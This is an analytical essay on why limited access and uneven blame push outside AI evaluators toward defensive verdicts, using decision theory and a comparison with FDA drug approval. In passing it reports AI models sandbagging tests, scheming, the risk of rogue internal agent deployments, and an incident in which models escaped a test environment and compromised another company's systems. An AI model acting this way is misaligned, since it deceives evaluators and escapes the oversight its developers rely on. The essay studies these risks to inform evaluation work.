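# How Opacity Pushes Third-Party AI Evaluators Toward Defensive Verdicts

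## What outside evaluators of AI systems judge, and what they cannot see

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system, or the review of its developer's safety claims, by a person or body outside the company that built it. It deals mostly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train and sell. These developers test their own models at length, but they also profit from releasing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that customers, insurers and governments are right to be sceptical of a company that assesses its own models. An outside evaluator has less to gain from a release, but sees far less of the system and often has to judge it on evidence that leaves the main question open.

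### Evaluators, clients and verdicts

The field is small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use from them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Irregular in computer security. Governments also run evaluators, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Commercial auditing, like the financial audits that listed companies buy, has hardly begun. The AI Underwriting Company,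 for instance, has proposed a standard that would help insurers tell audited models from unaudited ones.

Usually the developer asks for the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives three reasons to ask: to confirm tests the company has already run, to try the model with methods the company did not use, and to bring in expertise or staff the company lacks. Evaluators also work uninvited. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote twelve in partnership with a developer and three with no company involved. Those three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families whose weights anyone can download.

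Almost all outside evaluation of AI systems is voluntary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes safety frameworks in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluation only "as appropriate". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, however, requires its signatories to use independent evaluators. From 2028, an Illinois statute, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the statute.

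Outside evaluators report several kinds of results. An evaluator may report a measured capability, such as how far a model gets on a computer task without help. It may also judge a risk, as METR did in early 2026 after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opened their internal models to it for a pilot exercise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents working inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. An evaluator may also agree or disagree with a claim the developer has made, as METR was asked to do in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Or the evaluator may decline to conclude, either openly or by qualifying its verdict so heavily that no later event could contradict it.

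These verdicts vary widely in how much they depend on the evaluator's judgment. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. A dangerous-capability test generates a fact, and another team with the same access could repeat the test. Reviewing a developer's risk report means analysing evidence, and two competent reviewers might well disagree about it. Buck suspects that outsiders will generate only a small share of the facts that bear on the gravest risks, and that the companies will report the rest. If so, the most important verdicts will also require the most judgment, and they will rest largely on material that the evaluator did not collect. Fear of blame can influence a judgment about whether a risk is low much more than it can influence a benchmark score.

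### Three kinds of opacity

Some of the difficulty in evaluating AI systems comes from the models themselves and would remain even if developers were completely open. Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) stresses that the result is opaque even to the people who built it. Testing from outside cannot fully make up for this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant and may miss failures that only an unusual prompt triggers. The same model can also behave very differently from one application to the next, so a test in one setting is weak evidence about another. A capable model may even behave differently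 because it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues expect strategic underperformance, known as sandbagging, to become more likely as systems improve, and a low score from a sandbagging model should not reassure an evaluator.

Some limits come from developers, who decide how much access evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about the model, and time, and finds that evaluators have too little of each. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues list more mundane obstructions: severe limits on the rate of queries, updates during an evaluation that spoil earlier results, and providers substituting weaker versions of a model without notice when their servers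 are overloaded.

Working on the developer's premises does not always let evaluators see more. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Developers have reasons besides embarrassment to refuse such access. An outsider who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge.

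Readers also often cannot see the evidence behind an evaluator's published verdict. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they discuss it by codename. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he does not mean as an insult, for moving from private evidence to a public conclusion that relies on facts the report leaves out. Sometimes those facts are the developer's secrets, as in METR's review of the sabotage report, and sometimes they are the evaluator's own, such as the details of a dangerous-capability test. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessors without naming them.

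Hiding evidence from readers changes how they can judge the evaluator, though it does not affect the evaluator's own view of the system. Readers who see only the conclusion cannot tell a careful verdict from a careless one. If the system later causes harm, they are likely to judge the verdict by that harm because they have little else to go on.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues took their vocabulary from software and security testing, where a black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs and a white-box tester can also inspect the system's workings. In an AI audit, white-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activity as it computes, and the freedom to train it further. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between. They also added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data and other information about how a company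 built and uses the system.

Evaluators with the lowest level of access can use only the public product. They can test whether the system, with its safeguards in place, gives dangerous help to an ordinary user. However, they can do this only after release, and the safeguards may hide what the underlying model could do.

Query access before release, usually through a programming interface (an API), removes the delay. Some developers also supply a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, so an evaluator can test how well the model performs dangerous tasks that it might otherwise refuse.

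Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and an evaluator who can read it is better able to tell whether a model failed a task because it could not do it or because it held back. Researchers classify this access differently. Charnock and colleagues, in their taxonomy of access, treat it as an occasional addition to black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues consider it grey-box because it gives a partial view of the system's operations. The chain of thought may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models, when asked to explain their decisions, tend to give justifications that do not match their actual reasoning, and there is no obvious reason to trust a chain of thought more.

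An evaluator with access to a model's weights and internals can test whether it retains a harmful ability that its safety training merely suppresses. The test is to train the model a little further and check whether the ability returns, which an evaluator who can only send queries cannot do. Casper and colleagues point to several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures built into large language models.

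Non-public company information includes internal test results, incident reports, training data and interviews with staff. It helps answer questions about the company as well as the model, such as whether the developer would notice if one of its own agents misbehaved. These questions are the main reason some evaluators now seek to work inside developers with employee-like access. A developer can share documents while withholding the model's internals, so access to company information does not strictly rank above access to the weights. The four companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) supplied raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information.

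Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A few evaluators get early or privileged access, but mostly through a black-box API. The best current work reaches only the lowest level of the four-level assurance scale that they propose.

The published evidence for this finding covers only part of it. Brundage and colleagues cite *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. The survey covered social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. It excluded cooperative evaluations by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these deal with other domains, such as biosecurity. It is therefore good evidence about research on social impacts but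 poor evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. For those tests, Brundage and colleagues draw partly on their own considerable experience, as several of them work at METR or Apollo Research.

Later work supports the main point made by Brundage and colleagues. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that most third-party evaluations of frontier AI had still tested models through an API, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Brundage and colleagues had also written that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive chains of thought, but within months four companies had given them to METR. So the evaluators whose verdicts developers cite see more than the public does, and some see more than they did a year ago, but they still see much less than the developer.

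### False clearances, false alarms and defensive verdicts

An evaluator working from partial evidence can make two kinds of error. One is a false clearance, a favourable verdict on an unsafe system. For example, an evaluator might report a low risk because a model refused every request about nerve agents during testing, but after release users might find a wording that gets round the refusal. The other is a false alarm, an unfavourable verdict on a system that is safe enough. A model might score highly on a hacking test only because its training data contained the solutions, and the evaluator might then warn against a release that would have done no harm.

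Both definitions concern the whole system, whereas a test result concerns part of it. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy distinguishes false negatives, where a dangerous capability exists and nobody detects it, from false positives, where evaluators overestimate a capability. A false negative need not produce a false clearance, because the developer's safeguards may contain a capability that no one measured. Accurate testing also does not guarantee a sound verdict. Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can correctly establish that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. A clearance of the company would then be false even though every measurement in the audit was right.

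A defensive verdict is a different kind of failure because it is defined by the evaluator's reason for giving it. The evaluator chooses it to avoid blame, when the evidence and the public's interests would support a different verdict. For example, an evaluator might write that it cannot rule out serious harm, even though a model's tests clearly point to low risk, because it would be held responsible for a mistaken clearance but would lose nothing by giving a needless warning. That verdict would be defensive even if the model later turned out to be dangerous. A defensive verdict can also be lenient, if the evaluator has more to fear from the developer than from the public.

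Outsiders will find defensive verdicts hard to identify. An evaluator that writes "We cannot rule out serious harm" may be protecting itself or honestly reporting weak evidence. A harsh rating can also come from a policy of counting a company's silence against it. Buck recalls that the scorecard AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind thought the scorecard less credible as a result. Such a policy gives companies a reason to disclose, and here it exposed the evaluator to criticism that a milder rating might have avoided. To call a verdict defensive, one has to know or infer what the evaluator would have concluded if it faced no blame for erring in either direction.

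## How uncertainty and blame together set the verdict

Working out what an evaluator would have concluded without the fear of blame requires a model of how evaluators decide. A simple model from decision theory uses the probability that a system is unsafe, the severity of each error and the quality of the evidence. The figures in the worked example are illustrative because frontier AI has too short a record to estimate them.

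### The clearance rule

Suppose that an evaluator must either clear a system or refuse to clear it. Clearing has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe) × cost of a false clearance < P(safe) × cost of a false alarm

Here P(unsafe) is the probability that the system is unsafe, given what the evaluator knows, and P(safe) is 1 − P(unsafe). Each cost is how much worse the wrong verdict is than the right one for the same system. For example, the cost of a false alarm is what people lose when a safe system reaches them late or never.

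The cut-off for clearing a system depends only on how bad a false clearance is relative to a false alarm. If a false clearance is R times as bad, the evaluator should clear the system when P(unsafe) is below 1/(1 + R). This cut-off is 25% when R is 3 and about 4.8% when R is 20. An evaluator following this rule may therefore have to refuse a system that is probably safe. When R is 20, for example, a system with a 10% chance of being unsafe should not pass.

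### Costs to society and costs to the evaluator

The rule gives society and the evaluator different thresholds because their losses differ. Society bears the harm from an unsafe system that is released and loses the benefits of a safe one that is not. The evaluator bears a damaged reputation, lost work, and perhaps a lawsuit. Suppose a false clearance is 3 times as bad as a false alarm for society but 20 times as bad for the evaluator. Refusing clearance is then better for society when the chance that the system is unsafe is above 25%, and better for the evaluator when it is above 4.8%. If everyone agrees that the chance is 10%, society is better off with clearance but the evaluator is better off refusing.

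Fear of blame changes the evaluator's verdicts only between these two cut-offs, so those verdicts are the defensive ones. Below 4.8% the evaluator clears the system, and above 25% it refuses, whether it considers its own losses or society's. If the evaluator's ratio were lower than society's, its cut-off would be higher than society's and its defensive verdicts would be too lenient. This can happen when an evaluator depends on the developer.

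Defensive decisions appear to be common in organisations. In *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers described 2.5 of their ten most important decisions of the past year as defensive, and 17% said that at least half were. These are self-reports, and people probably under-report such behaviour. The survey also covered only part of the gap in the model, because it asked only about cases in which managers knew they were passing over the better option. An evaluator who has been through a scandal may sincerely feel that a 10% risk is too high, and such a question would miss that.

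Artinger and colleagues also distinguish defensiveness from risk aversion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an investment manager who thought an asset was overvalued might still have bought it because everyone else was buying. That choice protected the manager but exposed the firm to more risk.

### Adding imperfect evidence

So far P(unsafe) has been a given number, but in practice the evaluator starts with some belief about systems of this kind and revises it after testing. Suppose the evaluator summarizes all its evidence as one number, x, which measures the strength of the warning signs. For safe systems, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and for unsafe systems it follows N(d′,1). The distance d′ between the two means is the evaluator's discriminating power. Opacity lowers d′ because an unsafe system looks more like a safe one when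 the model sandbags or the developer refuses access to the weights.

From here on, let P(unsafe) and P(safe) stand for the evaluator's beliefs before it sees x. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the system is unsafe after seeing x are

P(unsafe | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] × L(x)

where L(x) is the likelihood ratio, that is, how many times more probable that value of x is for an unsafe system than for a safe one. For two normal curves with the same spread,

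L(x) = exp(−(x − d′)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

Putting the revised odds into the clearance rule, the evaluator should clear the system when L(x) is less than K, where

K = [P(safe) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(unsafe) × cost of a false clearance]

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for x gives the threshold. The evaluator clears the system when x is below

x* = d′/2 + ln(K)/d′

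The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the two curves, where an evaluator with no lean (K = 1) would place the line. The term ln(K)/d′ moves the line away from the midpoint. K measures how the evaluator leans before seeing any evidence. With no evidence, the evaluator would clear the system if K is above 1 and refuse if K is below 1.

Statisticians have known versions of this result for over sixty years. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) traces the idea of minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates to Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley, and derives the same threshold for clinical trials. In a trial, the counterpart of d′ grows with the square root of the number of patients, so doubling that counterpart takes four times as many patients. An AI evaluator could raise d′ by running more tests, but only if each test adds independent information. A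 safeguard that hides a dangerous capability from one query through the public interface will probably hide it from the next thousand too.

Psychologists call the same mathematics signal detection theory, and Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, apply it to intelligence analysts who must judge whether a country is secretly developing nuclear weapons. They imagine three equally skilled analysts with different thresholds. One raises many false alarms to avoid a single miss, one misses many weapons programmes to avoid a single false alarm, and one weighs both errors equally. Holding these analysts accountable can move their thresholds, but unless it also improves their ability or information, "all it can do is change the relative mix of errors".

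### A worked example

Suppose 90% of systems are safe and a false clearance brings the evaluator 20 times as much blame as a false alarm. Then K = 0.9 × 1 / (0.1 × 20) = 0.45. If the blame ratio is 3 instead, K = 0.9 × 1 / (0.1 × 3) = 3. The table gives the threshold for each case and the share of systems the evaluator clears.

| d′ | x* at ratio 20 | Safe systems cleared | Unsafe systems cleared | x* at ratio 3 | Safe systems cleared | Unsafe systems cleared |
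|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 73% | 8% | 1.55 | 94% | 33% |
| 1 | −0.30 | 38% | 10% | 1.60 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.5 | −1.35 | 9% | 3% | 2.45 | 99% | 97% |

At a ratio of 20, opacity makes the evaluator refuse almost everything. As d′ falls from 2 to 0.5, the share of safe systems it clears drops from 73% to 9%. The share of unsafe systems it clears first rises from 8% to 10%, because the evaluator mistakes more of them for safe ones. It then falls to 3%, because the stricter threshold excludes more of them than the added confusion lets through.

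At a ratio of 3, the same loss of visibility has the opposite effect. With d′ at 0.5, the evaluator clears 99% of safe systems and 97% of unsafe ones. About 9.8% of the systems it clears are unsafe, compared with 10% of all systems, so its clearance gives a reader almost no information.

Opacity therefore strengthens whichever lean prior belief and blame already create, because the term ln(K)/d′ grows in magnitude as d′ shrinks. Weak evidence seldom overturns the verdict the evaluator was already inclined to give. When 90% of systems are safe, the lean changes direction at a cost ratio of 9, where K equals 1. At that ratio, the evaluator clears 84% of safe systems and 16% of unsafe ones when d′ = 2, and 60% and 40% when d′ = 0.5. The lower d′ produces more mistakes of both kinds but no lean towards either.

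Opacity widens the defensive gap in the same way. Let society's cost ratio be 3 and the evaluator's 20, as before. Their thresholds are then about 0.95 apart at d′ = 2 and about 3.8 apart at d′ = 0.5. The evaluator's private costs lead it to refuse an extra 21% of safe systems when evidence is good and an extra 90% when evidence is poor. With poor evidence it also stops nearly all the unsafe systems that society's threshold would let through, but by society's own cost ratio this doesn't justify refusing so many safe ones. The evaluator fears blame equally in both cases, but when evidence is poor, it is less often strong enough to outweigh that fear.

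Real people may react less sharply than this. In *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, Locke and Robinson (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which participants told high tones from low ones and earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as for a low one. The ideal listener would have moved the threshold 0.4 standard deviations towards answering "high". Participants without anxiety or low mood moved it by 0.13 on average, about a third of the way. Such under-adjustment is common in perceptual tasks. It is uncertain whether professionals with careers at stake would under-adjust too, but the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

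The table also assumes that evaluators know how poor their evidence is. Tetlock and Mellers report that people tend to be overconfident in domains where they know little. Suppose d′ is really 0.5, but an evaluator with a cost ratio of 20 believes it is 1 and sets its threshold accordingly. It will clear 21% of unsafe systems instead of 3%. An evaluator that greatly fears false clearances can therefore still issue many of them if it overestimates what its tests can detect.

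### Why strictness does not prove defensiveness

The formula applies whether K reflects harm to the evaluator or harm to society. If a false clearance really does 20 times as much harm to society as a false alarm, an evaluator that ignores its own reputation will behave exactly as the ratio-20 columns describe. Whenever K is below 1, an unbiased evaluator clears fewer safe systems as d′ falls. A critic therefore can't tell whether an evaluator is defensive or public-spirited just from seeing that it approves almost nothing when it has poor access.

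Honest disagreement about prior probabilities makes the diagnosis even harder. Suppose two evaluators both face a cost ratio of 20, but one believes that 10% of systems are unsafe and the other believes that 3% are. Their values of K are then 0.45 and about 1.6. At d′ = 2, they clear 73% and 89% of safe systems, respectively. At d′ = 0.5, they clear 9% and 89%. Good evidence brings them most of the way to agreement, whereas under opacity each verdict mainly reflects the evaluator's prior belief. An outsider might easily mistake the stricter evaluator for a timid one, or the more lenient one for a captured one.

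Solving the formula for K gives the value that a given threshold implies. The clinical trial in Grieve's running example has 64 patients in each arm and a counterpart of d′ of about 2.83. For that trial, the conventional one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5% is optimal only if a false positive carries about 4.7 times the weight of a false negative. Researchers who use the convention accept that weight, even if they never considered it. The same calculation for an AI evaluator would require its threshold and its d′, which evaluators don't publish in this form. A critic would also need an agreed figure for how society weighs the two errors, to compare with the result. It would be better evidence of defensiveness if verdicts changed after blame changed, while the systems and tests stayed the same.

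### When abstaining is the cheapest choice

Evaluators can also decline to give a verdict. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when a machine that sorts items into classes should reject an item as too uncertain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a two-class version. If the penalty is 1 for either error and c for abstaining, the machine abstains when the probability of one class lies between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it gives an answer only when one class has a probability above 80%.

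An evaluator's errors have unequal costs, but the reasoning is the same. Let A be the cost of abstaining. Clearing the system has an expected cost of P(unsafe) times the cost of a false clearance, so abstaining is cheaper than clearing when

P(unsafe) > A / cost of a false clearance

By the same comparison, abstaining is cheaper than refusing when

P(unsafe) < 1 − A / cost of a false alarm

In both conditions, P(unsafe) is the evaluator's probability after it has seen the evidence. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 20 for a false clearance and A = 0.2 for abstaining, the evaluator abstains whenever the probability that the system is unsafe is between 1% and 80%. When 90% of systems are safe, it abstains on 60% of all systems at d′ = 2, on 97% at d′ = 1 and on practically all of them at d′ = 0.5. Because the loss from abstaining is so small, the evaluator abstains on opaque systems that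 it would have refused if it had to either clear or refuse them.

With these error penalties, abstaining is sometimes the best choice as long as its own penalty, A, is below about 0.95, which is nearly the penalty for a false alarm. A may also depend on what the system later does. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas in which the penalty for abstaining differs between the two classes. An evaluator is likely to face a larger penalty for abstaining on a system that turns out to be dangerous than on a harmless one, because people will ask why it gave no warning.

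*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The objection is partly right. An evaluator does not need the exact probability, only which side of each cut-off it falls on. But if one cut-off is 1% and the evaluator cannot tell a risk of 0.5% from a risk of 5%, it cannot tell which side the risk is on.

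How much abstention harms society depends on how the developer responds. If the developer gives the evaluator more access and has it test again, abstention may be the best outcome available. If the developer releases the system anyway, the result is much the same as if the evaluator had cleared it, except that the evaluator has not endorsed the release. Most outside evaluation is voluntary, so a developer can usually go ahead, and abstaining may do little to protect the public even when it fully protects the evaluator from blame.

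Reputation can also discourage abstention. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, model a decision-maker who consults an expert of unknown competence about a question that may be impossible to answer. Competent experts learn the answer if the question is answerable, while incompetent experts learn nothing. Since incompetent experts are ignorant more often, admitting ignorance looks like incompetence, and experts who care about their reputation prefer to guess. Checking afterwards whether the expert was right does not solve the problem. When a question is unanswerable, neither type of expert knows the answer, so the decision-maker cannot devise a penalty for guessing that affects only one type.

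When others can check whether a question was answerable, saying "I don't know" at the right moment becomes a sign of skill, because only a competent expert can recognise an unanswerable question. This suggests that abstaining hurts an AI evaluator less when outsiders can verify what it could not see. An evaluator that publishes a list of the access it requested but did not get gives readers a way to tell whether it abstained because the question was unanswerable or because it lacked skill.

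### Where the private costs come from

A false clearance tends to come to light when the system causes serious harm, and people then look for whoever approved it. A false alarm usually goes undetected, because nobody can prove that an unreleased system would have been harmless. Intelligence forecasts present the same difficulty, according to Tetlock and Mellers, who cite the long dispute over the Y2K computer bug as an example. If policy-makers act on a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been mistaken or it may have worked.

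This asymmetry can produce a defensive evaluator even if the public is fair. Suppose people blame an evaluator in proportion to the harm each error does to society, but only for errors they discover. Suppose also that a false clearance does 3 times as much harm as a false alarm. If false clearances come to light 80% of the time and false alarms 12% of the time, the evaluator can expect 3 × 0.80/0.12 = 20 times as much blame for a false clearance as for a false alarm. That ratio is enough to move the evaluator from the lenient columns of the table to the strict ones.

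The asymmetry is probably weaker in AI evaluation than in fields such as drug approval, where a refusal keeps the product off the market. When an AI evaluator warns against a release and the developer goes ahead, the public can see whether the warning was justified. The developer also has a strong incentive to publicise a false alarm. A false clearance can also go unnoticed, for instance if nobody traces a cyberattack back to the model that helped plan it.

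An evaluator also has a reputation to protect, because its future work depends on looking competent, which can mean agreeing with everyone else. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts who answer for outcomes beyond their control may herd towards a consensus because they reason that their employer cannot fire all of them. Being wrong does less damage to an evaluator's reputation when others made the same mistake, so a second evaluator may follow the first one's verdict, favorable or not, and be less independent than it appears.

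The people who assign blame can reduce its distorting effect by judging how the evaluator worked instead of what happened afterwards. Under this approach, called process accountability, an evaluator that ran the right tests and reported its uncertainty properly would not be punished for an unlucky clearance, so a wrong clearance would hurt it less relative to a wrong rejection. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can harden into bureaucratic ritual, with evaluators spending their effort on looking rigorous. It may also shield evaluators too well, because one that is penalized for neither kind of error has no private reason to be strict or lenient, but also none to be accurate.

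Accountability for outcomes can improve judgment. In a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters held accountable for both process and outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process alone. But the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, and events eventually settled those questions, revealing both overestimates and underestimates. An AI evaluator gives a handful of verdicts a year, and many of its false alarms are never discovered.

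In the German survey, Artinger and colleagues also identified a team's tendency to look for a culprit after a failure as a major cause of defensive decisions. That finding is a correlation, but it now has some experimental support. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers and found that defensive decisions increased when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader could make up for the lack of safety.

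Blame may also lead evaluators to look harder. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which AI auditors choose between expensive methods that can detect unsafe behaviour and cheap methods that detect nothing. It recommends that governments pay every auditor except those shown to have missed unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. In the model, these incentives can make it worthwhile to invest in better methods, which amounts to raising d′. However, real auditors, unlike those in the model, can wrongly accuse a safe company, and an auditor penalised only for misses can avoid the penalty just as well by clearing nothing. Its choice depends on which response costs less. If the developer controls the access that would raise d′, the evaluator may have no way to get better evidence and be able only to move its threshold or abstain.

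## What drug approval shows about unequal blame for errors

Drug regulators have had to choose between false clearances and false alarms for much longer than AI evaluators have, and they have left records that researchers can count. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. For the FDA, a false clearance is the approval of a drug that is harmful or does not work, and a false alarm is the rejection or delay of a good one. Most of the literature calls these Type I and Type II errors respectively, but a statistician who took safety as the default hypothesis would reverse the numbering.

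### The claim that officials fear only one error

In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained to Congress that he could not find one case in the FDA's history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a new drug, whereas hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. Critics of the FDA have since generalised his complaint. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on FDAReview.org, gives the hypothetical example of a boy who falls ill from the side effects of a new drug. Reporters film him in hospital, and viewers blame the company and the officials who approved the drug. If the boy instead has a disease that an unapproved drug would cure, his parents will probably never hear of the drug. Officials who value their careers will therefore take more care to prevent harm from drugs than harm from delay.

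Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) gives a well-known example of each error. The missed danger is the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. An FDA epidemiologist then suggested that the drug had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. The false alarm is the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The physician William Wardell estimated that this delay led to over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call his figure plausible but warn that it lacks a rigorous statistical method and that they know of nobody who has checked it. Both death tolls are disputable, but a controlled trial had shown that Vioxx was dangerous, while no trial records the people who die waiting for a drug.

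The FDAReview essay also quotes Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was ready to recommend a new form of human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. By Miller's account, his supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. That would be a defensive verdict in the strict sense, since the supervisor refused approval while accepting that the evidence supported it. However, this is a single anecdote from someone who became one of the agency's most active critics.

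Much of the commentary comes from people who want less regulation. FEE, a free-market organisation, published *A Deadly Caution* (2015), which places the victims of delay in "an invisible graveyard". The argument also has some academic support from outside that camp. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the FDA gives too much weight to harm it causes by acting compared with harm it allows by not acting, and that the wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse. On this view, officials might be too strict even if nobody blamed them. The FDAReview essay concedes that well-organised, vocal AIDS patients did make the FDA face some consequences for withholding drugs. So the victims of a false alarm can become visible if they know what they are waiting for.

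### Testing the 2.5% limit

Whether the FDA is too strict depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimated this harm from public-health data. By convention, a drug trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does not work. For 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States, they calculated what limit would do patients the least harm overall.

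Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the analysis, explain the method in detail. Half the patients in a trial receive the new drug and half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works or is useless and has side effects, with equal probability. Harm runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). For a false clearance, the harm per patient is c₁ = 0.07, which they estimated from American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. For a false alarm it is the burden of the disease that the patient goes on suffering:

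c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it is somewhat less bad than approving a useless one. The calculation also includes harm during the trial to patients who take a useless drug and to everyone waiting for a good one.

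For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues found that the best limit is between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the conventional 2.5% is about ten times too strict. For prostate cancer, the best limit is between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the convention is too lax. In the 2015 version, the best limit exceeded 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, all except prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

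The model's pass mark has the same form as the threshold in the clearance rule, except that strong evidence now counts in the product's favour. For a trial of a given size, the drug should pass if its test statistic exceeds

λ = d/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/d

where d is the average test statistic of a drug that works. The best pancreatic trial has 1,027 patients in each arm, which makes d about 2.8 and λ about 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60. The best prostate trial has 2,414 patients in each arm, so d is about 4.3 and λ is about 2.17 + 0.08 = 2.25. Unequal harms account for much of the leniency towards pancreatic drugs but for almost none of the strictness towards prostate drugs. The prostate limit is strict mainly because such a large trial can afford a high pass mark and still reject few good drugs.

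Two of the model's assumptions favour a lenient limit for pancreatic cancer. It assumes that an effective drug removes the whole burden of the disease, which few cancer drugs do, and that half of all candidates work. If a working drug relieved only a tenth of the burden and the trial size stayed the same, the best limit would fall from 28% to about 8%. If, in addition, only one candidate in five worked, it would be about 3%, close to the convention. These alternatives are only illustrations, but they show that the tenfold gap depends on inputs that people could reasonably dispute.

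The comparison also tests a fixed standard against a model and does not measure anyone's motives. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the usual error limits to manufacturing, where inspectors used them to check product quality. A uniform rule will be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, whereas fear of false clearances should make every limit stricter. Following a convention might still protect officials from blame, but the comparison does not establish whether they follow it for that reason. Montazerhodjat and Lo call criticism of regulators that ignores the severity of the disease "uninformed and vacuous". FEE nevertheless presented their paper under the claim that the FDA is "far too conservative".

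### Why errors depend on who applies

Isakov and colleagues take the drugs that reach the regulator as given, but companies choose which drugs to submit. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records of human testing for 16,723 drugs. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of these, about one in six, to the FDA, and had abandoned the rest or left their development unresolved.

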